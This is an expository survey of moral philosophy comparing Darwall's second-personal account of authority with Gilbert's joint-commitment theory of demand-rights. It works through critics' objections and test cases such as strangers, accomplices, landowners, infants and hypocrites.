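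Darwall calls the idea behind the first four steps Pufendorf's point. Samuel Pufendorf, a seventeenth-century German jurist, thought that moral obligations come from God's commands. But he also saw that a command creates an obligation only if people can recognise that they would deserve the penalty for disobeying it; fear of the penalty is not enough. Darwall thinks this undermines Pufendorf's theory, because if people can hold themselves to God's commands, they already have some authority over themselves, and so God is not the only one with authority.

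Unlike someone making a demand, a doctor giving advice can say "Trust me, you have good reason to take these pills" to a patient who will never understand why, because the reason depends only on whether the pills will do the patient good. Bella can't sensibly hold Arnold responsible for ignoring a reason he couldn't appreciate even after she pointed it out. In the interview *Morality from the Second-Person Standpoint*, Dall'Agnol (2006) asked Darwall about someone who seems to act freely but is under hypnosis. Darwall replied that he could not intelligibly hold such a person responsible, and that we are "making a bet" on the freedom of anyone we do hold responsible. If Arnold turns out to be acting on a hypnotist's suggestion, Bella's reproach was a mistake, though she can still push him off her foot.

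The last three steps make what Darwall calls Fichte's point. Johann Gottlieb Fichte argued in the 1790s that a person who summons another to act must recognise the other as free. Darwall defends the point with a case that seems to count against it, because the two people hardly look like equals. A sergeant orders a private to do ten push-ups, and he can't give her orders in return. But she thinks that he would be to blame if he disobeyed, and that he should be able to see this for himself. Suppose she then notices signs of disobedience and reminds him that she can put him in detention. She has to distinguish this warning, which her rank entitles her to give, from the same threat made by someone with no right to carry it out. She must admit that the second threat would violate the private's standing. So she has to concede that the private has some authority that doesn't come from the army.

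Critics reject the conclusion that this authority is equal and mutual. Lerm (2015), in *Moral reasons of our own*, endorses Gary Watson's objection that Darwall's premises don't entail it. The private can hold himself to the sergeant's order, but it doesn't follow that he can hold the sergeant to anything. Similarly, a feudal lord who demands that a peasant bow to him may believe that the peasant understands this duty, can bow because he owes it, and ought to feel guilty if he doesn't. That is all the first four steps require, and the lord still thinks the peasant has no claims on him.

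Step 5 is meant to stop the lord, since he too must see something wrong when a bandit forces the peasant to bow. But he can reply that the bandit has wronged the lord rather than the peasant, by usurping the lord's place, or that peasants have a claim against bandits and none against lords. Darwall can exclude these replies only if the peasant's standing comes from his competence alone, which is step 6 and which the lord denies. The argument is much more persuasive to someone who already thinks coercion wrongs the person coerced.

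The argument also shows, at most, what people must presuppose when they make demands, and Darwall agrees that an assumption of authority can be mistaken. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews asks why someone couldn't opt out of making and acknowledging demands, like Rousseau's solitary walker. Darwall thinks there could be a rational agent who only compared good and bad outcomes and never made or acknowledged a demand. He says such an agent would be missing something, but the reviewer doubts it, since an oak isn't defective for being unable to move about. This is a fair objection to the claim that reason obliges everyone to take part, but it matters less for people like Bella, who make demands and resent things every day.

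### The person wronged and everyone else

When Bella tells Arnold to get off her foot, she may be making two demands at once, one as the person whose foot it is and one as a member of the moral community. In *Bipolar Obligation*, Darwall (2013) says the first rests on her *individual authority* and the second on a *representative authority* that she shares with everyone, including Arnold.

Bella can use her individual authority as she likes. She can let Arnold stand on her foot, perhaps to practise an acrobatic routine. If he does it without her consent, she can complain, ask for compensation, let the matter drop or forgive him. Nobody else can do these things unless they act on her behalf. Representative authority leaves no such discretion, because no particular person gets to decide whether Arnold is held accountable for having done wrong.

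Darwall compares this to the difference between civil and criminal law. If a careless builder damages Bella's wall, she decides whether to sue, and the state generally can't sue on her behalf if she doesn't want to. If someone assaults her, the people and their representatives decide whether to prosecute, even though she is the victim. John Locke made a similar distinction in his account of life without government, where everyone has the right to punish a crime but only the victim has a right to compensation.

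The distinction helps Darwall respond to Jonker's doubt about the sand castle. He can say that the stranger who shouts at the man speaks with representative authority, and that only the child has the individual authority to accept or refuse the man's apology.

Representative authority gives people less than its name suggests. Darwall explains in a later paper, *Why Obligations Can't Be Bipolar (Directed) All the Way Down*, that he means the authority involved in the *attitude* of blame. If you read about a swindler in the newspaper, it is as fitting for you to blame him as for his victims to. It doesn't follow that you have the standing to express your blame publicly, and only the people he swindled have the standing to object or complain. So George, the neighbour who overhears the quarrel about the dishes, may privately blame the lazy partner without having the standing to tell him off.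 This makes Darwall's view more believable, but it leaves open when a third party has the standing to rebuke someone aloud.

Darwall also holds that individual authority can't exist without representative authority. If Arnold owes it to Bella to move and doesn't, he wrongs her. Wronging someone is wrong, other things being equal, and on Darwall's view an act is wrong only if its agent would be to blame for doing it without an excuse. Blame is one of Strawson's reactive attitudes, so whoever blames someone implicitly makes a demand of them, from a point of view that anyone can take up. Whoever says that Arnold has wronged Bella must therefore accept that people in general have the authority to hold him to account. Representative authority can exist without individual authority, however, since people may have duties that they owe to nobody, such as the duty to spare a redwood.

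Friedrich Nietzsche described a kind of debt that doesn't fit this picture. In his story of the origins of morality, early creditors took out their anger on debtors who didn't pay, but nobody thought the debtors were morally guilty. Darwall replies that these debts were not obligations in his sense, because failing to pay didn't morally wrong the creditor. He is entitled to limit his subject in this way, but the dependence then holds only for moral obligations, so we can't use it to determine what José owes Marta if they are on their way to rob the bank.

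### Accepting a complaint

Darwall has a demanding view of what it takes to accept a complaint. His example is Robert Mugabe, the former president of Zimbabwe, who arranged for thugs to beat and intimidate his political opponents. Darwall asks what attitude Mugabe could take to properly recognise a complaint from his victims and their authority to make it.

Darwall thinks Mugabe has to accept that his victims' complaint is legitimate. Mugabe could listen while they vent, put up with their anger as a burden, find it understandable in people who feel injured, or even think it would be unjust to avoid their retaliation, all without accepting this. To accept it, he has to regard their resentment as warranted because he is culpable. The appropriate response to resentment is guilt, so he has to blame himself and convey this to the people he wronged. Darwall cites Adam Smith's observation that a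 resentful person is less intent on making the wrongdoer suffer than on making him realise that his victim didn't deserve such treatment.

According to Darwall, when Mugabe blames himself, he does so from a point of view that anyone could share, which is a further reason to think that the victims' authority depends on everyone's. A critic could object that Mugabe only has to see that he trampled on his victims' own claims. Darwall's later paper suggests an answer. People can blame themselves, but they can't complain to themselves, because a complaint needs someone else to receive it. Mugabe therefore can't accept the accusation by repeating his victims' complaint to himself, and has to accuse himself from a standpoint that he can occupy too. This answer isn't conclusive, because Darwall also suggests that there may be a special form of guilt, corresponding to resentment, about having injured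 a particular person.

An apology requires more than guilt. Darwall imagines a victim who comes across the wrongdoer's diary, in which he admits his guilt and expresses sincere regret. This isn't an apology, because he didn't address it to her. To apologise is to make oneself answerable to someone who has the authority to accept the apology or not. An official letter of regret that nobody in the office feels also falls short, because it has no guilt behind it, even though it is addressed to someone.

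Forgiveness is likewise up to the victim. People close to her may have some standing to forgive, but not the same standing as she has. Darwall says that to forgive is somehow to move past holding the wrongdoer personally responsible, and the victim can do that only if she had the authority to hold him responsible.

### Wallace's objection

The philosopher R. Jay Wallace thinks that Darwall gets the order of explanation backwards. He and Ariel Zylberman hold that moral obligations fundamentally consist in claims that people have against one another, and that people can make demands because they have these claims. Schaab (2023), in *Second-Personal Approaches to Moral Obligation*, groups their theories with Darwall's because all of them explain obligation by the way persons relate to one another. But Wallace thinks Bella can demand that Arnold move because he owes it to her, whereas Darwall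 thinks her authority to demand it is part of what it is for him to owe it to her.

Wallace's objection concerns whether someone who makes a demand creates a reason or reports one that already exists. A sergeant who gives an order creates one. If moral demands worked like that, nobody would have an obligation until somebody made the demand, and slave owners would have done no wrong if nobody had made any demand of them. Zylberman calls this the problem of antecedence. But if Bella only reports an existing reason when she makes a moral demand, her authority looks like that of anyone who knows the facts. Wallace says that when he is indignant about Mugabe, he assumes that Mugabe had good reason to treat dissidents humanely, but this reason doesn't come from any authority of Wallace's. If anyone's authority is relevant, it is the dissidents'.

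Darwall agrees that the person who blames Mugabe doesn't create the reason, just as Bella had a right to her foot before she told anyone to keep off it. He thinks people who blame someone *second* a demand that the moral community already makes of everybody. He then presents Wallace with a dilemma of his own. If those who blame Mugabe have no authority over him, they are either only informing him of a standard (or of demands that others are entitled to press) or trying to direct his will with no right to do so. The first option leaves out the way blame tries to direct a person's will. The second makes blame just a kind of force, as Nietzsche suspected.

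Whether this argument works depends on what the moral community is. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reviewer contrasts two uses of "we". "We are in a snowstorm" can be true of scattered people who have nothing to do with one another, and such people can't make a demand together. "We are playing patty-cake" is true only of people who recognise each other as playing, and they could make a demand together. All the people in the world seem more like the people in the snowstorm. Darwall says the community is an ideal and need not exist, but Stern doubts that an ideal demand can create a real obligation, any more than a hypothetical contract can bind someone who never signed it.

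Schaab defends Darwall by arguing that obligations depend on what people can *legitimately* demand, whatever they actually demand. This deals with the case of the silent slaves, but it raises the question of what makes a demand legitimate. If a demand to be freed is legitimate because slavery is already wrong, the obligation comes before the demand after all. Schaab replies that the standards of legitimacy are internal to the practice of making demands. For Darwall, that practice commits people to respecting one another's equal authority. But this is the disputed conclusion of the argument from the foot, so if that argument fails, the reply to Wallace is doubtful too.

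Stern presses the objection by adding a passer-by. Arnold won't move, Bella is in agony, and the passer-by could help her easily and safely, so he seems to have an obligation to help. Darwall can say that Bella can demand his help, since she would rightly resent him for walking on. But suppose the passer-by helps simply because he sees that he would wrong her if he didn't, with no thought of what she may demand. Stern asks why we shouldn't say that he has responded to an obligation, and why the wrong isn't enough to explain that obligation.

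Darwall has another argument that directed obligations can't be the whole of morality, even if every particular duty is owed to someone. Suppose you have made one promise to Ann and another to Ben and can't keep both. You owe something to each of them, but to decide between them you need to know which promise is weightier, and Darwall points out that you don't owe the *weight* of a promise to anybody. In a second case, which Darwall adapts from Kamm, you are on your way to keep the promise to Ben when you find an accident victim who will die unless you donate a kidney. Darwall thinks it would be admirable to donate, though nobody can demand this of you. If you do, you break your promise, yet you don't seem to wrong Ben. Darwall says that this is because donating isn't wrong, and that this is a judgement about plain duty.

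These cases make it hard to do without plain duty, but they don't show that the authority to demand comes before the obligation. Wallace could accept that we need an overall verdict about what to do and still think that we reach it by weighing people's claims. But Schaab points out that Wallace treats claims as basic, so he can't agree with Feinberg that to have a claim just *is* to be in a position to claim something. He then has to explain why having a claim should put Bella in that position. Neither side has settled whether the authority or the obligation comes first, but both agree that Bella has a special standing to complain and that Arnold is accountable for what he does to her foot.

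### What second-personal competence requires

Darwall thinks that anyone with second-personal competence has the authority of a person, although he allows that others may claim rights on behalf of beings without it, such as animals. Taken together, his descriptions of this competence require a being to be able to:

1. Recognise that someone is addressing a demand to it, and distinguish this from a threat, a piece of advice or a cry of pain.
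2. See for itself, or at least once someone has pointed it out, whether the speaker has the authority to make the demand.
3. Comply because the demand is legitimate, and not merely out of sympathy, for the sake of a good result or to escape a penalty.
4. Choose freely whether to comply, as a person acting on a hypnotist's suggestion does not.
5. Work out, as one person among others, what people can reasonably demand of one another, even when nobody is actually making the demand.
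6. Make these demands of itself, and blame itself if it fails to meet them without an excuse.
7. Answer to those it has wronged, by acknowledging to them that their resentment is warranted and that they have the authority to complain.
8. Address demands to others and hold them accountable, while recognising that they have the same authority over it.

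## Where the two accounts disagree

Gilbert and Darwall agree that Marta can demand that José keep walking, and that Ruth can demand her two hundred pounds. They disagree about what must be true of two people before they can give each other this standing. They also disagree about people who have made no agreement, such as Bella and the stranger standing on her foot.

### Which comes first, the authority or the commitment?

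In a 2020 commentary on Tomasello's work, Darwall argued that no actual group can create obligations unless its members already have authority over one another. Suppose José asks why it should matter to him that "we" decided to go to the bank. Marta can reply that he was one of the people who decided. On Darwall's view, her reply works only if José was already able to make himself answerable to her and she already had the authority to hold him to it.

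Carassa and Colombetti (2013), in *On the Normativity of Interpersonal Reality*, make this more exact. They distinguish people's rights and obligations from their power to create new ones. Ann has, in relation to everyone, both a right that nobody tread on her foot and a power to make agreements. If she and Bob agree to go dancing on Saturday night, the resulting obligations bind only the two of them. The agreement therefore gives Ann something new to demand, but she already had the standing to make demands. Stern points out that this makes it less puzzling that people can bind themselves by promising, just by saying that they do, since they already have authority over themselves and others.

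Gilbert answers that the standing comes from the will and needs no moral premise. *Creature Construction and the Morality of Shared Agency* describes a buyer, Dee, who wants some human-like creatures to carry a heavy table up her steps, play string quartets and amuse themselves nicely in their free time. The Bratman firm offers creatures that each keep an intention only as long as the others keep theirs. Dee worries that one of them will change its mind and walk off. The firm could add a moral sense, but it can't guarantee the results, since a creature might become a follower of Ayn Rand and quit whenever it felt like it. The Gilbert firm instead gives its creatures an understanding of joint commitment and the power to make one. They know that they can't cancel a commitment alone and owe it to one another to do their parts. Dee fears that they will live in dread of rebukes, but she signs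 up after the firm assures her that they will often help a creature that falls behind, and will even owe it to the others to help.

None of this requires the creatures to have moral concepts. Gilbert even says that their obligations to one another are relations between the parties, not requirements, and that they may express these relations through demands and rebukes. Moral ideas can come later. If you and four others return from a stag hunt, and one of them hands out large pieces of meat to everyone but you, you may feel that this is unfair. For Gilbert, fairness is a moral idea that joint commitment doesn't contain.

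If such creatures are possible, people could have standing without any prior moral authority. But the story stipulates that the firm can give its creatures the power to make joint commitments, which is the power Darwall thinks needs explaining. The firm could make a creature believe that the others are entitled to rebuke it without making that belief true.

The two accounts also differ on whether the creatures can make demands of Dee, who owns them and decides what they will commit themselves to. On Gilbert's account they can make demands of one another but apparently not of Dee, since they have made no joint commitment with her. For Darwall, it would depend on whether they can recognise a legitimate demand and hold themselves to it. If they can, they have the competence that he thinks gives a person authority over everyone, and they could demand that Dee stop ordering them about.

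Gilbert can grant part of Darwall's point without giving up much. Marta can't commit José to a walk on her own, but this may not show that he already has authority over what he does. She can't make up his mind for him either, and that seems to be just a fact about how decisions work. A joint commitment may need both wills for the same reason. Accountability is harder for Gilbert to explain. When Marco asks why making the commitment with Anna gives her any authority over him, the appeal to co-authorship doesn't fully answer his question. Darwall can reply that Marco and Anna already had the authority to bind themselves to each other, and used it. Yet Bella's authority to tell strangers to get off her foot doesn't explain how two people can gain the authority to demand a walk to the bank from each other just by saying "Let's". Darwall's account also needs a power to make agreements, and saying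 that persons have it simply as persons doesn't explain how it works.

In chapters 11 and 12 of *Rights and Demands*, Gilbert doubts that morality contains the kind of rights and directed obligations that people have when they act together. In 2023 *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* published four sets of comments on the book. Three of the commentators took up this doubt, namely Richard Arneson, Gary Watson and Darwall (2023), in *On Margaret Gilbert's Rights and Demands*. In *Responses to Darwall, Watson, Arneson, and Helmreich*, Gilbert (2023) discusses morality and the will as different normative sources, and what people presuppose when they form a joint commitment.

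Gilbert has a challenge for Darwall too. *Chloe and Fern, Cam and Donna* (Watson, 2023) quotes her remark that a demand-right needs a ground and "cannot just 'be there'". If she is right, Darwall can't just show that everyone who makes demands assumes that persons have authority. He must also explain what gives them that authority. He says their competence does, but the feudal lord rejects this answer when he denies that his peasant has any claims on him.

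### Six test cases

Since neither side has a complete explanation of where standing comes from, it helps to compare what the two accounts imply about particular people.

| Case | On Gilbert's account | On Darwall's account |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger stands on your foot | You have no demand-right, unless you are both parties to something like a shared social rule | You can demand that he move, simply as a person |
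| Partners in a crime | Each can demand that the other go through with it, though neither should | Neither has a moral obligation to the other to go through with it |
| A bystander scolds someone for a broken promise | The bystander has no demand-right, unless he is a party to a relevant joint commitment | He shares the authority to blame, but only the promisee can complain, release or forgive |
| A landowner tells people to keep out | She can demand this of people jointly committed with her to the law, but it is doubtful whether she can demand it of outsiders | She can demand it of everyone, once something settles that the land is hers |
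| An infant needs food | She has no demand-right, but may have rights of another kind | She has no authority of her own, but others can claim food on her behalf |
| The person making the demand has defaulted or is a hypocrite | He keeps his standing while the joint commitment lasts, but may be wrong to use it | He keeps his authority as a person, but can't consistently exempt himself |

### Strangers and accomplices

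Darwall built his account on the case of Bella demanding that Arnold get off her foot. Gilbert conjectures that all demand-rights come from joint commitments. As Watson reconstructs Gilbert's reasoning, if this is true and nobody can will moral rights and obligations into existence, then there are no moral demand-rights, and so Bella has none against Arnold.

Watson finds this conclusion startling because it seems to conflict with central parts of ordinary morality. He adds that the conflict may be smaller than it looks, since "demand-right" is a technical term, and that Gilbert hedges many of her claims. She writes, for example, that it is "at least not clear" that demand-rights exist outside joint commitments. Hans Oberdiek (2019), in a review of *Rights and Demands*, reports that she denies that human rights are demand-rights but doesn't deny that people have moral rights.

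The conjecture is the weak point, because it depends on Gilbert having ruled out Darwall's explanation. She thinks a moral requirement can't single Bella out, because if Arnold breaks one, either everyone has the same standing to demand that he comply or no one does. But Bella seems to have the special position that Darwall calls individual authority, since only she can give Arnold permission to stay where he is. Gilbert needs to show that Bella doesn't have it. Her explanation of demanding as demanding something as one's own makes this harder, since Bella's foot is clearly Bella's own. Gilbert could reply that Bella is demanding Arnold's movement, which isn't hers in the way her foot is. That is true, but a person can have a very good claim to an action without being its co-author.

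Gilbert could also say that Bella and Arnold belong to a society whose members are jointly committed to a rule against treading on people. This would give Bella standing, but it would give everyone else who is a party to the rule the same standing. It would also leave out a tourist who arrived that morning, whom Bella can surely tell to get off her foot. Gilbert suggests that if we want human beings to have demand-rights against all other human beings, we may have to create joint commitments that don't exist yet, but Bella's complaint seems valid without them.

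Gilbert's account fits accomplices better. Suppose Marta goes into the bank with a gun while José waits in the car, and he loses his nerve and drives off. When she next sees him, we would expect her to say "We had a deal!", and Gilbert thinks she would be right. A reviewer of Gilbert's 2006 book *A Theory of Political Obligation* calls the view that people can owe each other their parts in an immoral or coerced plan "perhaps her most startling claim". It is less startling given that Gilbert doesn't count these obligations as requirements.

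Darwall would probably treat Marta's complaint as he treats the debts in Nietzsche's story of the early creditors. On that reading, she is claiming something, but José has not morally wronged her by refusing to help with a robbery. Watson is also unpersuaded that joint commitments always create demand-rights. What robbers say does not settle the matter, because people who feel let down freely use the language of debts and deals, and Marta might say the same thing if José had only let her think he would come.

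### Bystanders and landowners

Sreenivasan argues that Gilbert's equivalence between owing someone an action and that person's standing to demand it can fail in both directions.

Sreenivasan recalls that when he and his brother were toddlers in Germany in the 1960s, strangers in the park kept correcting the way his mother was raising them. They evidently believed they had the standing to demand that she do her duty as a mother. Sreenivasan doesn't say they were right, but we can imagine a society, like Locke's people without a government, in which everyone is entitled to tell everyone else to do their duty. Even there, a mother wouldn't owe it *to the strangers* to bring up her children well, though she would if Gilbert's equivalence held. Sreenivasan thinks an account of what rights are shouldn't depend on whether such strangers have the standing they claim.

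Darwall can explain the case easily. The strangers are using, or trying to use, an authority that belongs to everyone, and the mother's duties are still duties to her children. Gilbert has two possible replies. She could say that the strangers can insist but aren't making demands in her sense, because they aren't demanding anything *as theirs*. Or, if the people in the park really are jointly committed to a rule about bringing up children, she could accept that the mother owes it to them, as fellow parties, to follow it. Members of a strict religious community might well say that a negligent parent had let the whole community down, so this reply is less odd than it first sounds. But what the parent owes the community is different from what she owes the child, and Gilbert's account explains only the community's complaint.

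Sreenivasan's other objection concerns property. Only the person who made a promise has to keep it, but everyone else has a duty to the owner of a field to stay off it. Joint commitment suits promises because it binds only the people who enter it. To explain the owner's right, Gilbert would seem to need a joint commitment among everyone in the world. The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius did base property on such a universal agreement, and Robert Filmer and Locke ridiculed him for it. Sreenivasan adds that Gilbert can't avoid the objection by saying that owners have some other kind of right, because her equivalence also covers duties, and people plainly have a duty to the owner. He concludes that either some standing to demand doesn't come from joint commitment, or "standing to demand" means one thing for promises and another for property.

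Gilbert's account of law gives her a partial answer. According to Dávila's *International Practice of Human Rights as Legal Demand-Rights*, Gilbert thinks that a legal right doesn't in itself give anyone a reason to respect it. Its force comes from a joint commitment among the members of a society to uphold their legal system, which lets each of them demand that the others respect the right. A landowner can therefore tell her fellow citizens to keep out, but it is harder to explain what entitles her to say this to a hiker from abroad who has made no such commitment. Gilbert sees a similar gap in the case of human rights, and says that a broader joint commitment would be necessary to give residents who aren't citizens the standing to demand that the state respect these rights.

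A further problem arises even among citizens. If all of them are jointly committed to the law, each owes it to all the others not to trespass, so the landowner seems to have no more standing than her neighbours. Gilbert could say that the law they are committed to upholding gives the owner a special position. But then the content of the law, not co-authorship, explains why the field is the owner's business in particular.

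Gilbert treats human rights in much the same way, as legal demand-rights that states create by joint commitments such as treaties. Dávila objects that the treaties don't present human rights this way. They "recognise" the rights, and the preambles of the two main international covenants trace them to the inherent dignity of the human person. In Velásquez Rodríguez v. Honduras (1988), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights also described human rights as attributes of human dignity. Gilbert could answer that even if people already have the rights, they get the legal standing to demand them only when states agree to provide it. Dávila replies that states provide it because they believe the rights are morally sound. That may well be their reason, but it doesn't show that people had the standing beforehand.

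Darwall doesn't need a treaty or a universal agreement, since on his account everyone has to respect the owner's authority. He does need something else to explain why this field is hers. Being a free and rational person gives her the standing to demand that others respect her property, but it doesn't determine where her property ends. Locke's explanation was that people come to own land by working on it, while Hegel based property on personality.

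### Infants

A three-month-old infant can't demand that her parents feed her, release them from doing so or commit herself to anything. Most people would still say that her parents owe it to her to feed her and wrong her if they let her go hungry. Sreenivasan asks how Gilbert can account for this. Critics have long put the same question to Hart, who explained rights by the right-holder's control over someone else's duty.

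Kamm and Gilbert disagree less about the standing to demand than one might expect, since Kamm grants that a right in her sense needn't bring that standing with it. Kamm's concern is how directed duties relate to demand-rights. She holds that if the infant has a right to food, somebody owes a duty to the infant in particular, and she takes Gilbert to deny this. In her 2025 reply, Gilbert says that it depends on what each of them means by a directed duty. She classes Kamm among the philosophers who explain rights by moral status, for whom a duty to the infant is a plain duty that responds in some way to the infant's status. Gilbert treats the duty and the standing as one relation and cites Matthew Kramer's comparison with a single slope that goes up from one end and down from the other.

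The reply shows that Kamm and Gilbert can both be right if they are talking about different relations. But if parents can owe something to an infant in one sense of "owe" and José can owe something to Marta in another, Gilbert's theory explains only the second sense. It does not explain why neglect wrongs the infant. Gilbert may accept this limit, since she set out to explain only demand-rights.

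Darwall also has some difficulty here. An infant lacks second-personal competence, so others have to claim things on her behalf. But a guardian who claims food for an infant is asking for what the infant is already due. If so, something can be due to a being that has no authority to demand it, and the obligation seems to come before the authority, as Wallace said.

In a paper written after his dissertation, de Kenessey (2019) rejects the two usual explanations of directed obligation. He argues that my being obligated *to you* to do something neither requires nor follows from your having a right to it, in the sense of "right" that most moral and political philosophers have in mind. He also denies that a directed obligation is a moral obligation plus some special connection to you, which supports Gilbert's doubts about the "duty-plus" assumption. Gilbert could accept his claim about rights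 too, because a demand-right is not a right in the usual sense.

### Obligations without entitlements

Unlike an infant, an adult is able to make demands, but a demand can still be out of place even when somebody owes her something. Mario Attie-Picker (2023), in *Against the Entitlement Model of Obligation*, uses two everyday cases to argue that this happens often. In one, a hungry homeless man asks you for something to eat, and you have a sandwich that you know you probably won't want. In the other, you and your wife have agreed to cook on different days, and Tuesday is one of hers. One Tuesday she is dealing with an emergency at the hospital where she works, and she calls to ask whether you can make dinner.

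The man asks for your sandwich, and your wife asks you to cook dinner. "Give me that sandwich!" and "Cook me some dinner!" would sound wrong, because it is your sandwich and your evening off. But if you refuse your wife, after thinking it over, because you would like a nap, Attie-Picker thinks she may justifiably resent this and expect an apology. Attie-Picker also thinks the man may resent you if you would rather throw the sandwich away than give it to him. If so, they can hold you accountable for refusing something they couldn't demand. Attie-Picker concludes that you have an obligation to each of them, although neither is entitled to what you ought to give.

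Few philosophers have noticed this possibility. Even Jonker and Wallace, who doubt that the standing to demand explains directed obligation, assume that if you have an obligation to someone, they can demand that you fulfil it.

Gratitude gives Attie-Picker further evidence. When you cook on Monday, your wife thanks you out of good manners, since you have only kept your side of the agreement. On Tuesday she is actually grateful. People are sometimes grateful to those who keep promises, but Attie-Picker says they are grateful for the promise itself. Your wife's gratitude on Tuesday also doesn't depend on how good the dinner is, since she would still have reason to thank you if you tried hard and burnt it.

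Someone could reply that refusing to cook is bad but permissible, so your wife can blame you even though you had no obligation. Philosophers have described people who seem to deserve blame for a permissible act, such as a doctor who tries to poison a patient with a pill that turns out to be the cure. The doctor's act may be permissible because it cures the patient, but the doctor doesn't do it for that reason. But you would be napping because Tuesday is your day off, which is the fact that is supposed to make your nap permissible, and this only makes you look worse. Attie-Picker adds that if blame, guilt, apology and forgiveness are all in place, there is little point in refusing to call cooking an obligation.

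The two evenings also call for different arguments. If you want to spend Tuesday finishing a novel, your wife will try to persuade you that her emergency matters more than your book. If you want to do the same on Monday, she will say "But we have an agreement" instead of discussing the book.

The dinner is a more convincing example than the sandwich, because some people believe that the hungry have a right to food and would see nothing wrong with their demanding it. It is also a bigger problem for Darwall than for Gilbert. Gilbert can say that the agreement gives your wife a demand-right to dinner on Monday and that any obligation you have on Tuesday is a moral one, which is the kind of separation she already argues for. She would only have to avoid calling the Tuesday obligation a directed obligation in her sense. Darwall holds that blaming someone already involves making a demand, so he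 is mistaken if your wife can blame you on Tuesday without being entitled to demand anything.

Darwall can reply that "Cook me some dinner!" sounds wrong because it is an order, and that there are other ways to make a demand. Once your wife has explained the emergency, and your only reason to refuse is that you want a nap, she could naturally say, "Come on, you can't leave me to do it tonight." That sounds like a proper demand. On this reading, she couldn't demand dinner at the start of the call because neither of you yet knew whether you had a good reason to refuse. The reply is plausible, but it doesn't explain why she should be so much more grateful on Tuesday than on Monday.

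### Default and hypocrisy

People can also seem to lose the standing to make a demand through their own conduct. Ann says to Bob, "If you do the laundry, I'll make dinner," and Bob agrees. He doesn't do the laundry but demands dinner anyway. Carassa and Colombetti, who take the example from Gilbert, say that each has a responsibility to the other on condition that the other does his or her part. Bob hasn't done his part, so he has nothing to demand.

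They contrast this with Ann and Bob dancing a tango, where each is responsible for the success of the whole dance. If the laundry powder runs out, it is up to Bob alone to buy more, but if he struggles with the steps, Ann has a reason to help him. Even in the tango, though, what each has to do depends on the other living up to their responsibility, so Ann is released if Bob walks off the floor, though not if he is just clumsy.

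These conditions give a sensible answer when only one person defaults. Their implications are less clear if Bob does no laundry and Ann makes no dinner, because each can say that the other's failure released them. On Gilbert's account, by contrast, each can rebuke the other, because both have broken a single commitment that binds them both.

Gilbert has more trouble with Bob's demand for dinner. On her account nobody can cancel a joint commitment alone, so Bob doesn't cancel it by ignoring the laundry, and he seems to keep his standing to demand that Ann cook. She could say that they committed themselves to dinner *in return for* laundry, so Ann doesn't violate the commitment by waiting. In other cases she could say that someone who walks out has in effect offered to end the commitment, and that the other party is free to accept. If neither reply fits, she can still distinguish having a standing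 from being justified in using it.

Hypocrisy can spoil a person's rebuke without weakening his demand, and the hypocrite may have done nothing to the person he is rebuking. Suppose Daniel, who still hasn't repaid Ruth, lectures his cousin Simon about unpaid debts when Simon is late with the fifty pounds he owes Daniel. Simon can fairly say, "You're one to talk," but he can't fairly keep the money.

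This is awkward for Gilbert, because she treats the standing to demand and the standing to rebuke as the same relation. She has to say that Daniel still has the standing to rebuke Simon but ought not to use it. That may be right, but "You're one to talk" sounds more like a challenge to Daniel's standing than a complaint about his timing.

Darwall can say more about what is wrong with the lecture. Anyone who holds another person accountable assumes that both of them can make the same demand of themselves, but Daniel exempts himself from the standard he applies to Simon. He doesn't lose his authority as a person, since he is still competent to make and answer demands, but he can't consistently use it until he admits that he is in the wrong too. Simon might accept the rebuke "Neither of us has behaved well about money." Darwall's distinction between the two kinds of authority also matters here,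 because Daniel has lent Simon money and so has an individual authority that his own debts don't affect. If he lectured a stranger about the stranger's debts, he would have only the authority he shares with everyone, which he couldn't consistently use while exempting himself.

### Do they mean the same thing by "standing"?

Sreenivasan concludes twice that either Gilbert's theory is false or "standing to demand" has more than one meaning. The test cases suggest that it has more than one, and that Gilbert and Darwall don't always mean the same thing by it.

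Gilbert and Darwall agree that a demand puts pressure on someone and therefore needs authority behind it. Gilbert agrees with the philosopher John Skorupski that to demand something is already, in a way, to enforce it, and Darwall says that a demand without authority is just an attempt to force someone. Both also deny that the authority comes from the demand's good effects.

The two accounts differ most clearly on what happens when someone ignores a demand. As the reviewer of *The Second-Person Standpoint* explains, a private who disobeys a valid order in some sense wrongs the sergeant rather than merely making a mistake. For Darwall, people with authority over someone can hold him responsible, which involves blame and guilt. Gilbert separates rebuking from blaming. On her account, Marta can call José back to something they set up together, and whether he deserves blame is a separate question.

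This explains many of the verdicts. The accomplice who drives off has ignored a demand in Gilbert's sense, but he isn't to blame for refusing to help with a robbery. The husband is to blame for taking a nap on Tuesday, even though he hasn't broken the agreement about dinner. A friend who breaks an ordinary promise for no good reason has ignored a demand in Gilbert's sense and is also to blame. This is probably why philosophers so often use promises as their example and don't notice that there are two things to explain.

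The disagreement is about more than words. Gilbert conjectures that only a joint commitment can give someone the standing to demand an action as his or her own, and the landowner seems to be a counterexample even in her sense of "standing". Darwall claims that people couldn't make agreements without already having authority over one another, and this would apply to Marta's standing as much as to Bella's.

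### Can the two accounts be combined?

Carassa and Colombetti try to combine the strengths of both accounts. They start with Darwall's idea that persons are answerable to one another, and add that two people can create further responsibilities that hold only between them. Both people must contribute intentionally. Bob can make himself answerable to Ann only if she accepts the authority to hold him responsible, and both must know that he has done so and that she has accepted. These conditions are close to Gilbert's for a joint commitment.

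Carassa and Colombetti disagree with Gilbert on two points. They think people need some second-personal authority before they can create these responsibilities, and they drop her idea that people who are jointly committed must do something "as a body". In one of their examples, Bob promises Ann that from tomorrow he will smoke in the garden, and Ann says that this is a very good idea. They created the responsibility together, but Bob can fulfil it on his own by smoking outside.

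Gilbert has difficulty explaining why Daniel owes the two hundred pounds to Ruth and not to the pair of them. On the combined view, he owes the money to Ruth because she accepted a position that he offered to her alone. The combined view can also explain why Bella can make demands of a stranger, but only Marta can demand that José keep walking.

Gilbert could accept the combined view and keep her description of how people bind themselves to each other, but she would have to give up her conjecture that joint commitment is the only source of demand-rights and her claim that the will can create standing without any prior authority. Darwall would give up very little, so the combined view is only as strong as his argument that persons have a basic authority over one another. Someone who thinks the feudal lord has a good reply to that argument will still want to know where Ann and Bob got the power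 to make an agreement.

A more modest combination accepts both accounts without basing either on the other. On this view, people have one kind of standing because of what they have set up together and another because they are persons, and whether the two have a common source is left open. This fits the verdicts about Bella, Marta and the Tuesday dinner at least as well, and it doesn't depend on Darwall's argument. It also allows Marta a complaint against the accomplice who drove off, without implying that he did anything morally wrong. Carassa and Colombetti would first have to decide whether the authority people have as persons includes the power to bind each other to a robbery.

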